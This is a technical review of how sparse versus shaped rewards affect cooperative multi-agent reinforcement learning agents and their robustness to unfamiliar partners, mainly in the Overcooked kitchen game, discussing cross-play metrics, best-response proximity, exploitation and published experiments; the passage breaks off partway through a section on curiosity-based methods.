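# How reward sparsity affects the robustness of cooperative multi-agent policies

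## Reward frequency, partners and what can go wrong

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to do a joint task in a shared environment. A designer supplies a numerical reward for doing the task well and decides when the agents receive it. A sparse reward is zero except at rare events, often when the team completes the task. A dense reward arrives at many steps, usually for progress along the way. The choice has a large effect on how fast agents learn. It may also affect which strategies they settle on and whether those strategies still work with partners that behave differently from the ones they trained with.

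Reward frequency, meaning the number of non-zero rewards an agent receives per step or per episode, is only part of the answer to that last question. What the additional rewards are given for and which agent receives them matter at least as much. The evidence for this answer is largely indirect, because no experiment seems to change frequency alone and then measure how far a partner can exploit the resulting agents. The closest experiments change several features of the reward at once, or test agents only with unfamiliar partners who share their goal.

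### How agents learn from reward

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, set out the standard formal picture. At each time step the environment is in some state: in a kitchen game, the position of every cook and the contents of every pot. An agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, a probability for each action in each state. Learning adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards with later ones scaled down:

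$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 20 received 60 steps ahead adds about 10.9 to the return.

With several agents, the next state depends on all their actions, and each agent $i$ has its own reward function $R_i$. If all the reward functions are identical, the game is fully cooperative. If they sum to zero, one agent's gain is another's loss. Mixed-motive games fall between these two, and their agents can benefit from working together but still have reasons to compete.

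A shared reward gives all agents the same goal, but it makes learning harder. If one cook does something useful while the other blocks a doorway, both receive the same reward, which doesn't show who earned it. Du and colleagues point out that individual rewards are easier to learn from, though they can also set each agent's interest against the group's. With either kind of reward, each agent has to learn while its partners' behaviour keeps changing, because they are learning too.

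### The Overcooked kitchen

Much of the research on cooperation with new partners uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version, in which two cooks share a small grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery gives each cook 20 points, and test episodes last 400 steps. A cook can move in four directions, stand still or "interact" with the square in front of it. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks collide, and in one, Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone.

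The 20 points are the task reward, which agents get for doing what the designers want. Carroll and colleagues also rewarded agents in training for placing an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while soup was cooking and picking up the soup, and reduced these extra rewards to zero as training went on. Adding such rewards is called reward shaping, and phasing them out is called annealing. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on Overcooked, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) both use the common values of 3 points for the onion, 3 for the dish and 5 for the soup.

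For a rough estimate of how fast one ideal cook could work alone, Tomilin and colleagues allow 18 steps for handling objects, 20 for cooking and the rest for walking. In a hypothetical kitchen where the onions, plates and serving counter are each two steps from the pot, their formula gives 52 steps per soup, or seven soups in a 400-step episode. The cook would then receive seven non-zero rewards per episode from the task reward alone, and 42 with shaping. While shaping is active, the intermediate rewards add 17 points per soup to the 20 for delivery, making up nearly half of the cook's total reward.

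Intermediate rewards help because an untrained agent acting at random will almost never complete the whole sequence, and until it does, a delivery-only reward gives it nothing to learn from. *CooT* (2025) calls the game's reward "extremely sparse" for this reason. It also gives the usual argument for annealing the intermediate rewards, which is that they are absent at test time, so agents that still depend on them can do badly then.

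### Four meanings of "sparse"

The word covers at least four properties of a reward, and it helps to keep them apart.

One factor is rarity, which is reward frequency in the strict sense. It does not depend on the size of the reward. For example, a delivery in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) earns 1.0 rather than the 20 used elsewhere, which does not make the event more or less rare. The number of rewards per episode, however, depends on episode length, which that paper extends to 1,000 steps.

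Rewards also vary in how long after an action they arrive. The delivery reward arrives when a cook hands over the soup, immediately after the last action but long after the first onion. A longer cooking time increases this delay without changing which events are rewarded. In CoGrid's *Overcooked*, another implementation of the game, soup cooks for 30 steps instead of 20. Delay matters because the value of an early action often depends on what follows. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the example of picking up a key, which means little if the agent never opens the door.

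Cooking environments also differ in which agents receive a reward. CoGrid's standard kitchens reward both cooks when either puts an onion in the pot, but in its variant with a queue of customer orders, only the cook who adds the ingredient receives the 3 points. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a related cooking game. It splits each delivery reward equally and gives each intermediate reward only to the agent whose action caused it.

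Finally, the effect of a reward depends on which events earn it. *OvercookedV2* (2025) adds several recipes to the game and notes that the usual intermediate rewards can then go wrong, since an agent may earn points for putting an ingredient in the pot that the current recipe does not call for. These rewards are as frequent as before, but they can now reinforce a mistake. Among the test partners of Yang and colleagues, some earn 10 points for taking an onion from the dispenser and others lose 20, so the same event is rewarded in ways that push behaviour in opposite directions.

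Most comparisons of sparse with dense reward change several of these properties together. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents under three reward schemes on a sequence of their easiest kitchens. They scored agents by the number of soups delivered, as a fraction of what one ideal cook could deliver alone. Agents scored 0.90 with dense shared rewards, 0.84 with dense individual rewards and 0.19 with shared rewards given only for deliveries.

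Only the recipient of the reward differs between the 0.90 and 0.84 results, and the gap is small enough to lie within the reported uncertainty. The researchers did observe that agents rewarded individually tended to use different onion piles and pots, which was sometimes more efficient and sometimes kept them from settling on a stable arrangement. The fall to 0.19 is far larger, but removing the intermediate rewards made reward rarer and later and also changed which events earned it. The result is good evidence that delivery-only reward makes learning hard, but it is not evidence about robustness, because a team that has barely learned to make soup has little cooperation to test and the comparison did not involve new partners.

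*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) deals more directly with partners. The test partners all had the same task reward but had trained with different random weights, from 0 to 10, on six intermediate features, such as placing an ingredient in a pot or standing near the soup. One group of agents trained on ten deliberately varied sets of weights and was combined by majority vote. A comparison group used the same set all ten times. Across three kitchens, groups trained with the two best methods of choosing varied weights earned 62 to 119 per cent more task reward with the unfamiliar partners than the comparison group did.

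This is direct evidence that the content of the shaping rewards matters for cooperation with unfamiliar partners. But reward frequency also varies, because a weight of zero removes a reward altogether, while a reward for standing near something can be given on many consecutive steps.

### Conventions, self-play and cross-play

Agents usually train by self-play, with copies of themselves or with a fixed set of partners who learn alongside them. Agents trained this way can coordinate poorly with new partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers, and both earn 1 point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together soon agree on a lever and score 1.0 every time. Agents from separate training runs have probably settled on different levers, so their expected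 score when paired is only 0.1.

An agreement of this sort is a convention, one of several equally good ways to divide or order the work, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to swerve left or right when they meet. Each robot avoids crashing with its training partner, but robots from independent training runs crash half the time.

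Cross-play exposes such failures by pairing agents from different training runs. The wider problem is called zero-shot coordination because the partners get no practice together. Under the rules described in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), designers may agree beforehand on a learning method, but each must run it independently, without agreeing on random seeds. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes letting agents read where their partner's attention lies, so that they can settle on a choice during play.

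In the lever game, agents are rewarded immediately after a single step, so there is no doubt about which action earned the reward, yet they still fail completely with strangers. Prompt and frequent reward therefore cannot be enough to prevent fragile conventions. This is an argument from a toy game, but it fits what Carroll and colleagues saw in Overcooked, where self-play agents became rigid even though they had received intermediate rewards early in training. In one kitchen, the agents used only the top pot and would stand waiting for a human to serve soup from it while the human was filling the bottom one. In another, they relied on traffic flowing either clockwise or anticlockwise and kept colliding with people who went the other way. These observations are informal, and the paper has no comparison with agents rewarded only for deliveries, which might have been more rigid or less.

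### Three kinds of partner

Conventions mainly cause problems with unfamiliar partners who are willing to cooperate. Such a partner shares the agent's goal but has different habits, or perhaps a preference the agent has never encountered. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where agents can serve several kinds of soup. Every agent in a pool trained by self-play learned to make only onion soup, because tomato soup takes many extra moves. An agent that learns from such a pool has no experience with a person who prefers to make tomato soup.

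A shirking partner shares in the reward but leaves the hard work to others, which economists call free-riding. In practice, how much this harms the team depends on whether the agent can take over the missing work. The benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues includes a static partner, a crude stand-in for a shirker. A capable agent can still make soup beside it in an open kitchen, but no agent can in a divided one, where each cook can reach only some of the stations.

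Self-interested partners have their own reward, which partly conflicts with the agent's. Du and colleagues argue that an agent that may meet such partners has to cooperate with like-minded strangers and resist exploitation, and therefore needs some way to work out whom to trust. An agent doesn't learn this in ordinary Overcooked training, because its partner always shares its interests. Yang and colleagues include one test of this kind, a mining game in which the agent meets ready-made cooperators, defectors and a mixture of the two.

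### Why shared reward rules out exploitation

Fragility is a loss of team score when the partner changes, whether or not the partner gains from it. Exploitation is a partner's gain at the agent's expense. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference between competition and cooperation with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent expects the human to play well and plans for a score of 3, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent relies on the human to do their part in a plan worth 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1. Assuming a perfect partner is therefore safe in the competitive game but exposes the agent to a large loss in the cooperative one, even though the human isn't trying to exploit it.

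With a fully shared reward, a partner can do this kind of damage but cannot strictly exploit the agent, which would require raising its own return while lowering the agent's. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the expected returns of the agent and the partner. If both receive the same reward at every step and discount it equally, then $J_1 = J_2$ for every pair of policies. Any change in the partner's behaviour that lowers the agent's expected return by 50 points therefore lowers the partner's by the same amount.

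The argument holds only if the partner cares about nothing but the shared reward. Consider an invented case in which two working cooks deliver ten soups and earn 200 points each. If the partner idles, the team delivers five soups and each cook earns 100, so idling hurts the partner as much as the agent. Now suppose that working takes effort that only the partner bears, equivalent to losing 120 points. The partner then nets 80 by working and 100 by idling. Idling now exploits the agent under the same shared reward, because the partner gains 20 points while the agent loses 100.

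Individual shaping rewards can create a similar gap during training. If only the cook who places an onion gets the 3 points, two cooks holding onions will compete for the last free place in the pot, even though they share the delivery reward. Annealing the shaping rewards to zero realigns their interests, but the agents may keep competitive habits afterwards, and a good team score would not rule this out.

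The same care applies to partners built by someone else. Powell and colleagues mention self-driving cars from different companies, which all aim to reach a destination but may weigh speed against safety differently. If those weights were only training aids, a mismatch between two cars is a fragility problem. But if one car still acts to maximise its own weighted mix of speed and safety, it may gain time by forcing the other to brake. The two cars are then in a mixed-motive game, even if their designers call it cooperative.

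## How to measure robustness to a change of partner

### Self-play, cross-play and the gap

Suppose a designer trains a pair of agents eight times with the same method and reward, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance events in training. Pairing an agent from each run with a partner from every run gives an eight-by-eight grid of scores. The scores on the diagonal come from agents that trained together, and the rest come from agents that trained in different runs.

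Let $J(i,j)$ be the expected return when an agent from run $i$ takes the first position and an agent from run $j$ the second. For $S$ runs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the average self-play score (SP) and the average cross-play score (XP) as

$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J(i,i), \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(i,j).$$

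The second sum covers both $J(i,j)$ and $J(j,i)$, so every pair plays in both positions. This matters in kitchens where one side has the onions and the other has the pots. Yang and colleagues swap positions for the same reason. Their agents play five episodes in each position with each of 12 partners, or 120 episodes in all.

The difference SP − XP is the self-play–cross-play gap. A large gap suggests that agents rely on conventions from their own training run. The ratio XP/SP is the share of its self-play score that an agent keeps with partners from other runs. One failed run can greatly lower the cross-play average, which is presumably why Hu and colleagues also reported the average without the worst agent.

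### Why weak agents can look robust

An agent that never learned to make soup scores zero with its training partner and with everyone else. The gap between those scores is zero, the best possible value, although the agent cannot cooperate with anyone. This is the main confound in comparing sparse with dense reward, because sparse reward often produces weaker agents.

The numbers below are invented, but they show how much can depend on the choice of measure.

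| Measure | Dense-trained agent | Sparse-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play score | 200 | 80 |
| Cross-play score | 120 | 60 |
| Gap | 80 | 20 |
| Share kept with strangers | 60% | 75% |

The dense-trained agent delivers twice as much soup with an unfamiliar partner, so it is the better choice when total output matters. The sparse-trained agent is more robust if we measure the drop in score after a change of partner or the share of the score kept. Neither ranking shows whether reward frequency affected the conventions that the agents learned, because the agents also differ in skill. At 20 points a soup, the dense-trained pair delivers ten soups and the sparse-trained pair four. Delivering ten soups may require close timing that a new partner could disrupt, while two cooks who mostly ignore each other might manage four.

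Comparing agents at equal skill removes much of this ambiguity. Suppose the designer saved a version of the dense-trained agent from earlier in training, when it also scored 80 in self-play. If that version scores 70 in cross-play, the dense-trained agent was more robust at that skill level, and its later losses appeared as its skill increased. If it scores 40, the sparse-trained agent was more robust even at equal skill.

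Wolski and colleagues exclude very weak agents by setting a minimum self-play score. They trained 176 policies using 22 versions of the same learning method and discarded 11 versions for falling below the minimum. This helps avoid mistaking incompetence for poor coordination, but the remaining agents can still differ in skill.

### Fixed partners and best-response proximity

In the invented comparison, each agent is also tested with a different set of unfamiliar partners. The dense-trained agent plays with other dense-trained agents, which cook better and so raise its cross-play score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) adds that partners trained by the same algorithm share an architecture, so the agent may have some prior knowledge of them. The paper instead uses a one-sided score, which Lucas and Allen proposed in 2022, and pairs each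 agent with the same 40 partners from four ordinary self-play methods.

A fixed set of partners makes the comparison fairer, but the average score still mixes easy partners with hard ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, address this with best-response proximity (BR-prox). For an agent $\pi$ and a partner $\sigma$, the two-player version is

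$$\text{BR-prox}(\pi,\sigma) = \frac{J(\pi,\sigma)}{J(\widehat{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)}.$$

Here $\widehat{BR}(\sigma)$ is an agent trained to work with $\sigma$. If this specialist earns 60 with a slow partner and the tested agent earns 54, BR-prox is 0.9. If the specialist earns 200 with a skilled partner and the tested agent earns 100, BR-prox is 0.5, even though the team made more soup. The hat marks an approximation, since training may not find the best specialist. A poor specialist makes the tested agent look better than it is and can push the ratio above 1.

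Wang and colleagues also applied the measure to a football drill in which three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. Six methods designed for new partners averaged 0.31 to 0.40 goals per episode, but their BR-prox values were 0.66 to 0.81 because even the specialists scored only about half a goal per episode. Self-play agents reached a BR-prox of 0.20.

An agent that makes no soup has a BR-prox of zero, however well the specialist agents it is compared with perform. But a value of 0.5 could come from a skilled agent with the wrong conventions or from a weak agent with harmless ones, so the self-play score is also needed to tell the two apart.

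### How ZSC-Eval chooses its partners

Partners that differ only in their random seeds may have nearly the same habits, which would limit the variety of the test. Wang and colleagues therefore give each candidate partner its own reward, made up of the task reward plus weighted terms for up to three events, such as picking up a dish or putting an ingredient in the pot. Including the task reward discourages sabotage. Each candidate trains alongside a specialist that receives only the task reward, and the researchers drop candidates that cannot complete a single delivery even with that specialist. In Overcooked, this produces up to 194 candidates.

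Wang and colleagues next choose a smaller set of partners that call for different skills. Two partners may behave differently but need the same response, so the researchers compare the specialists instead of the partners. The vector $\theta_i$ contains counts of how often specialist $i$ performs each event. The similarity of two specialists is $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$, and the diversity of a set is the determinant of the matrix $K$.

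Suppose one specialist places six onions and serves no soup, while another places none and serves two soups. Their vectors are $(6,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the determinant is $36 \times 4 = 144$. If both specialists place six onions and serve nothing, the determinant is zero, so the second partner adds nothing to the test. The toolkit samples many sets of partners and keeps the one with the largest determinant. It also adds earlier versions of the chosen partners that earned about half their final score, so that the tested agents also meet less skilled partners.

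To check the result against people, Wang and colleagues collected valid data from 145 participants, each of whom played 14 rounds with seven kinds of agent in two kitchens. They then ranked five of the training methods by their scores with people and with each kind of artificial partner, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is identical. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, where cooks share a ring-shaped path around a long counter, the correlation with the human ranking was 1.00 for the ZSC-Eval partners, 0.60 for a program trained to imitate people and 0.10 for self-play partners. In the smaller Coordination Ring kitchen, the values were 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70.

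With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90, so small differences between correlations mean little. The correlation of 0.10 is harder to dismiss, because the method that did best with people ranked fourth with self-play partners. A designer who compared reward schemes using only self-play partners could similarly misjudge which works best with people.

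### Worst partners and exploitation

ZSC-Eval summarises BR-prox across partners by averaging the middle half of the values. This steadies the estimate, but it also drops the partners that a safety test should care about most. If an agent scores 0.9 with six partners and 0 with two, the middle half averages 0.9. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread as well. A simple addition is the worst score over a set of partners $P$:

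$$W(\pi) = \min_{\sigma \in P} J(\pi,\sigma).$$

Every agent has a low raw score with a partner who can barely cook, so the worst BR-prox is often more informative than the worst raw score. Both figures cover only the partners in the set, so deciding whether an agent is ready for release includes searching for more damaging partners.

None of these measures detects exploitation, because they record only one score. ZSC-Eval's partners do have rewards of their own, but BR-prox ignores them, so a low value does not show whether the partner gained anything. Where interests differ, a test has to record two returns: $J_A$ for the agent and $J_B$ for the partner, including any private costs such as effort. Let $\sigma_0$ be a cooperative partner used as a baseline and $\sigma^*$ the partner policy that earns the partner most against this agent. The partner's gain and the agent's loss are then

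$$G = J_B(\pi,\sigma^*) - J_B(\pi,\sigma_0), \qquad L = J_A(\pi,\sigma_0) - J_A(\pi,\sigma^*).$$

Exploitation requires both $G$ and $L$ to be positive. For the cook who saved 120 points' worth of effort by idling, $G$ is 20 and $L$ is 100, assuming that idling was the cook's best option. If $G$ is positive and $L$ is negative, the partner has found a way to cooperate that benefits both agents. With fully shared reward and no private costs, $L = -G$, so exploitation is impossible.

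Measuring $G$ requires training an exploiting partner, and training may miss the most effective strategy, so the measured $G$ is usually a lower bound. Competence is a confound here as well. A sparse-trained agent might resist exploitation merely because it makes no soups for a partner to exploit.

### High scores without cooperation

Two cooks can also reach a high score while hardly working together. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod et al., 2025) argues that task reward can hide this, especially when a person compensates for an idle or inflexible agent. The paper instead counts how often one cook's action makes a later action by the other possible. If one cook leaves an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, that is one interdependence. It counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the cooks did not just pass it back and forth.

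Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained by four methods that use varied partners. In Counter Circuit, where each cook can make soup alone, two kinds of agent scored 120 in self-play, but one pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies per round and the other 1.82. The researchers also paired the agents with 36 people. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks need each other, the correlation between interdependence and task reward was 0.81, compared with 0.19 in Counter Circuit.

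Human players often tried to start an exchange. In Counter Circuit, the agents failed to act on 70 to 98 per cent of these openings, depending on the training method, compared with 37 to 41 per cent in Forced Coordination. This is good evidence that agents can score highly without responding to a partner. It doesn't mean that more interdependence is always better, because an agent that can finish a soup alone may ignore a helpful person but will also do better with a partner who never helps. Counting these exchanges is most useful for diagnosing how a team earned its score. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* also measures behaviour, by counting blocked movements per delivery, which can show when partners get in each other's way.

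In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added constructive interdependence to the training reward with a weight of 0.3. The agents then cooperated more by this count, and their task scores were similar. A designer who does this needs a separate test of cooperation, because training now rewards the agents for raising the count itself.

### A fair test of reward frequency

Delivery-only reward differs from the usual shaped reward in more than frequency. A cleaner experiment would reward the same agents for the same events, but less often.

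A lottery can make rewards less frequent without delaying them. In the frequent condition, placing an onion always earns 3 points. In the rare condition, it earns 9 points with probability one third and otherwise nothing, and every other reward follows the same rule. The expected reward for each event is unchanged, so each policy has the same expected return in both conditions. The ideal lone cook who received 42 non-zero rewards per episode would now receive 14 on average. Rewards become noisier, which is hard to avoid when they are rarer and larger. Saving up the points and awarding them every 50 steps would also reduce frequency, but it would add delay. No published comparison seems to use the lottery design.

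The researcher would save versions of each agent throughout training and compare those with equal self-play scores, at several skill levels. Agents in the rare-reward condition may need more training to reach a given level, so the researcher would also compare agents after equal training time. Both comparisons should include a count of the runs that never learned the task, because dropping failed runs without counting them would hide a disadvantage of rare reward.

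Scores should count only the task reward, since shaping rewards would inflate them. Both groups should be tested with the same outside partners, some trained with frequent rewards and some with rare ones, in case agents coordinate better with partners trained like themselves. The choice of kitchen also matters, because in Wang and colleagues' tests the training methods performed almost equally well in Forced Coordination and another common kitchen, where even self-play agents did well.

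Such an experiment would need many seeds. *PopGen* (2026) compares self-play with fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a pool of self-play agents and their earlier versions. In Overcooked, fictitious co-play averaged 157 points with its training partners, compared with 134 for self-play. With new partners, fictitious co-play averaged only 41 points, compared with 63 for self-play. The ranking reverses, as in the invented example, but the standard deviations across five runs ranged from 52 to 151. The 23-point difference with new partners has a standard error of about 37, so it could easily be due to chance. With the same spread, each method would need about 54 runs for a 23-point difference to reach twice its standard error.

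Playing every agent with every other does not produce independent results. Eight runs give 28 possible pairs, but three weak agents would affect 18 of them. Wolski and colleagues use each run in only one pair when they calculate confidence intervals. They also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, and a handful of runs can miss some of them. Agents from different versions of the code scored 4.85 together, against 4.89 for agents from the same version, so varying the random seed was a reasonable substitute for using independent developers. That result covers one game and one training method, and the versions did not differ in their rewards.

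## Training on the task reward alone

Rewarding agents only for finishing the task means designers don't have to guess which intermediate steps are useful, and agents can't collect extra reward at the task's expense. But agents get no reward to learn from until they complete the task by chance, which is rare for one agent and far rarer when the task needs two.

### Why a second learner makes success rarer

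Suppose each of two untrained cooks happens to do its half of a task in 2 per cent of episodes, independently of the other. Together they complete the task about once in 2,500 episodes (0.02 × 0.02), whereas a cook whose partner always did the other half would succeed about once in 50. Over 50,000 episodes, the two untrained cooks would have about 20 successes instead of 1,000. If the task also had a part for a third untrained cook, with the same 2 per cent rate, the success rate would drop to once in 125,000 episodes, and the training run would probably contain no successes.

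These figures are only illustrative, but the same multiplication also weakens each cook's incentive to improve early in training, when its partner rarely does its half of the work. If a delivery earns 20 points, a cook that does its half in every episode averages 0.4 points with a partner that does its half 2 per cent of the time, compared with 16 points if the partner does so 80 per cent of the time.

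Real kitchens are more complicated. Onions stay in the pot once a cook has put them there, so success is more likely because the two halves do not have to happen at exactly the same time. Cooks can also block each other, which makes success less likely. Where one cook can make a soup alone, the team does not need two chance successes in the same episode.

Results can vary widely between runs in Forced Coordination, the kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) ran five versions of a learning method there, 25 times each. The median return was zero for every version. The best version's average of 4.77 came almost entirely from one run that reached 117, while the other 24 averaged about 0.1. The researchers varied how agents allow for each other's learning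 and did not compare rewards, so the results do not show how much of the failure was due to sparsity.

### Necessary steps that earn nothing

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) argues that the difficulty of a task depends on whether its required steps earn a reward, as well as on how often agents receive one. It uses the Laser Learning Environment, a grid crossed by coloured laser beams, where a team of agents has to reach a set of exits. An agent can block a beam of its own colour by standing in it, which lets the others pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. Collecting a gem or reaching an exit earns 1 point, while a death loses the team 1 point and ends the episode. Blocking a beam or getting past one earns nothing, although the team cannot finish without doing both.

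Molinghen and Lenaerts define the problem on a graph of the task, where each edge is a possible move from one state to another. A bottleneck is a smallest set of edges whose removal would cut every route from the starting states to the goal. It has zero-incentive dynamics if no move in it earns more than the base reward, which is usually zero. Overcooked with delivery-only reward has such steps. For example, every onion soup needs a third onion in the pot, and putting it there earns nothing.

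The researchers trained five algorithms, with 16 random seeds each, on a map with four agents and three lasers. Earlier work had shown that two of the algorithms, VDN and QMIX, could not complete this map. Two others, HAVEN and MASER, try to identify subgoals for the agents, which should have given them an advantage, but neither did better than VDN. Both completed the task once the researchers removed the zero-incentive dynamics.

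The likely reason is that these methods need some reward before they can help the team find more. MASER chooses subgoals from states with a high estimated return. Until the team has reached the exits a few times, that estimate is no higher for the far side of a laser than for anywhere else. Molinghen and Lenaerts hypothesize that HAVEN also depends on subgoals earning some reward. Methods that compare successful episodes with failures have a similar problem, since they need some successes first.

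Rewarding agents for reaching unfamiliar states might get them past the first laser, but they can later lose that skill. Molinghen and Lenaerts cite an earlier example of an agent that must learn to swim and to climb. Curiosity may lead the agent to learn to swim, but it then forgets how while learning to climb, before it has earned any reward for using the two skills together.

Their next experiment comes close to isolating delay. On a map with two lasers, the team received an additional reward the first time each agent crossed each beam. The researchers gave this reward either immediately or one to four steps later, in a form designed to leave the best policy unchanged, and trained agents with VDN on 30 seeds. Agents learned a good policy much faster with the immediate reward than with no additional reward, and the sooner the reward followed the crossing, the better the policy was. Reward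 density was the same at every delay, so this is direct evidence that timing itself affects learning. The test measured how often agents reached the exits with their training partners, so it does not show how they would do with new ones.

Molinghen and Lenaerts also describe a small map where reward density and difficulty rise together. They define density as the share of possible transitions that earn a reward. Removing four unrewarded transitions raises density from 3 in 101 (2.97 per cent) to 3 in 97 (3.09 per cent), but random exploration then reaches the goal less often. The agent therefore receives fewer rewards per episode, even though density has risen. The example is a good reason not to judge a task's difficulty by its reward density, but it is not evidence that frequent rewards make learning harder.

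### HSP and MEP without intermediate rewards

An appendix to *CooT* has the closest comparison of delivery-only and shaped reward for agents paired with new partners. It uses two established training methods, both of which first produce a varied pool of partners and then train one agent to work with all of them.

The methods vary the pool in different ways. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, the paper with the tomato-soup example, introduces Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP). HSP gives partners different private rewards, so one might favor handling onions and another might avoid picking up dishes. Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) encourages the pool as a whole to spread its choices across many actions. Both methods give the final agent a memory, so it can respond to what its partner has done so far.

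The researchers trained each method once with the usual shaping rewards and once with only the task reward. They used three seeds and tested every agent with 10 unfamiliar partners in each kitchen, except the kitchen with several recipes, where they used 15. The table shows the average return with these partners and the standard deviation across seeds.

| Kitchen | HSP, shaped | HSP, sparse | MEP, shaped | MEP, sparse |
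|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 134.0 ± 2.2 | 130.9 ± 5.2 | 127.4 ± 5.7 | 133.5 ± 3.8 |
| Bothway Coordination | 55.0 ± 3.6 | 41.8 ± 37.0 | 22.8 ± 5.6 | 13.1 ± 3.7 |
| Coordination Ring | 41.1 ± 10.0 | 10.2 ± 10.1 | 40.3 ± 3.5 | 4.6 ± 1.4 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 29.4 ± 3.8 | −1.9 ± 1.7 | 16.6 ± 1.2 | 5.6 ± 10.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 21.4 ± 1.7 | 8.3 ± 4.6 | 1.9 ± 0.4 | 2.4 ± 0.8 |
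| Overall, as reported | 56.2 ± 2.4 | 38.8 ± 7.4 | 41.8 ± 0.8 | 34.0 ± 3.3 |

Without shaping, the overall score fell from 56.16 to 38.77 for HSP and from 41.81 to 33.97 for MEP. The reported scores without shaping are slightly higher than the five-kitchen averages of 37.87 and 31.84, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion. Each drop is about four times its standard error, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

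The effect of removing reward shaping depends on the kitchen, which the overall scores don't show. Shaping made little difference in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has its own ingredients and serving counter and the two can work largely apart. Across the other four kitchens, removing it cut the average score by about 60 per cent for HSP and 69 per cent for MEP.

This only partly fits the idea that sparse reward is most harmful when success depends on two learners. In Coordination Ring, either cook could make a soup alone, yet the losses were among the largest. The cooks share a narrow loop and easily get in each other's way, which may make even a solo delivery hard to discover by chance. In Bothway Coordination, where the plates and serving counter are all on one side and the cooks need each other, HSP's average loss was smaller.

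That last average is also unreliable because its standard deviation, 37.0, is nearly as large as the average. Scores of 0, 56 and 70 would give almost the same average and standard deviation, so one or more of the three agents may have learned very little while the others did as well as the shaped agents.

### Failure to learn or fragile cooperation?

With new partners in Coordination Ring, the sparse-trained HSP agents deliver about one soup every two episodes. The comparison does not include the agents' scores with their training partners, so it is unclear whether the agents never learned the task or learned conventions that the new partners do not share.

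Best-response proximity, which falls from 0.49 to 0.11 for HSP in the same kitchen, does not settle the matter either.

Some of the scores do suggest that agents failed to learn. In the kitchen with several recipes, a wrong soup loses 10 points, and the sparse-trained HSP agents averaged −1.9. An agent that delivered only one wrong soup every five episodes would score about the same. The researchers attribute the drops to the difficulty of exploring with such sparse reward. This is reasonable, but without the missing scores, fragility can't be ruled out as an additional cause.

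Most likely, only the second stage of training in *CooT* was sparse, and the agents learned beside partners that had already been trained. *CooT* describes the sparse agents as using only the task reward "throughout training", but the researchers loaded the partner pool from agents saved by ZSC-Eval instead of training it themselves, and they list training settings only for the second stage.

If so, the experiment avoids much of the joint exploration problem. The second stage lasts 10 million steps, or 50,000 episodes of 200 steps. In the earlier illustration, two beginners would succeed 20 times in that many episodes, while a beginner whose partner does its half 80 per cent of the time would succeed 800 times. Training both partners from scratch on sparse reward could therefore do more damage than the table suggests.

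The paper's agent scored 68.8 overall, higher than any other agent in the table, and the researchers stress that it relies only on sparse reward. But it learned by imitating 36 agents that already knew how to respond to their partners, so it never had to discover how to make a soup. Its score supports learning from good examples but provides little evidence about what agents learn when they explore with sparse reward.

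### When sparse-trained agents score higher

On some tasks, agents trained with sparse reward do slightly better than agents trained with dense reward. In *Wonder Wins Ways*, Pan, Liu and Wang (2025) propose CERMIC, a curiosity method that adds a reward for transitions that improve the agent's model of the environment, and adjusts this reward according to what the other agents seem to be trying to do. They trained agents using CERMIC and two other methods on dense and sparse versions of three tasks from a simulator for teams of robots. The sparse versions had no rewards for partial progress, only a large one for success. In the Balance task, for example, agents earn it only when they bring an object to its goal.

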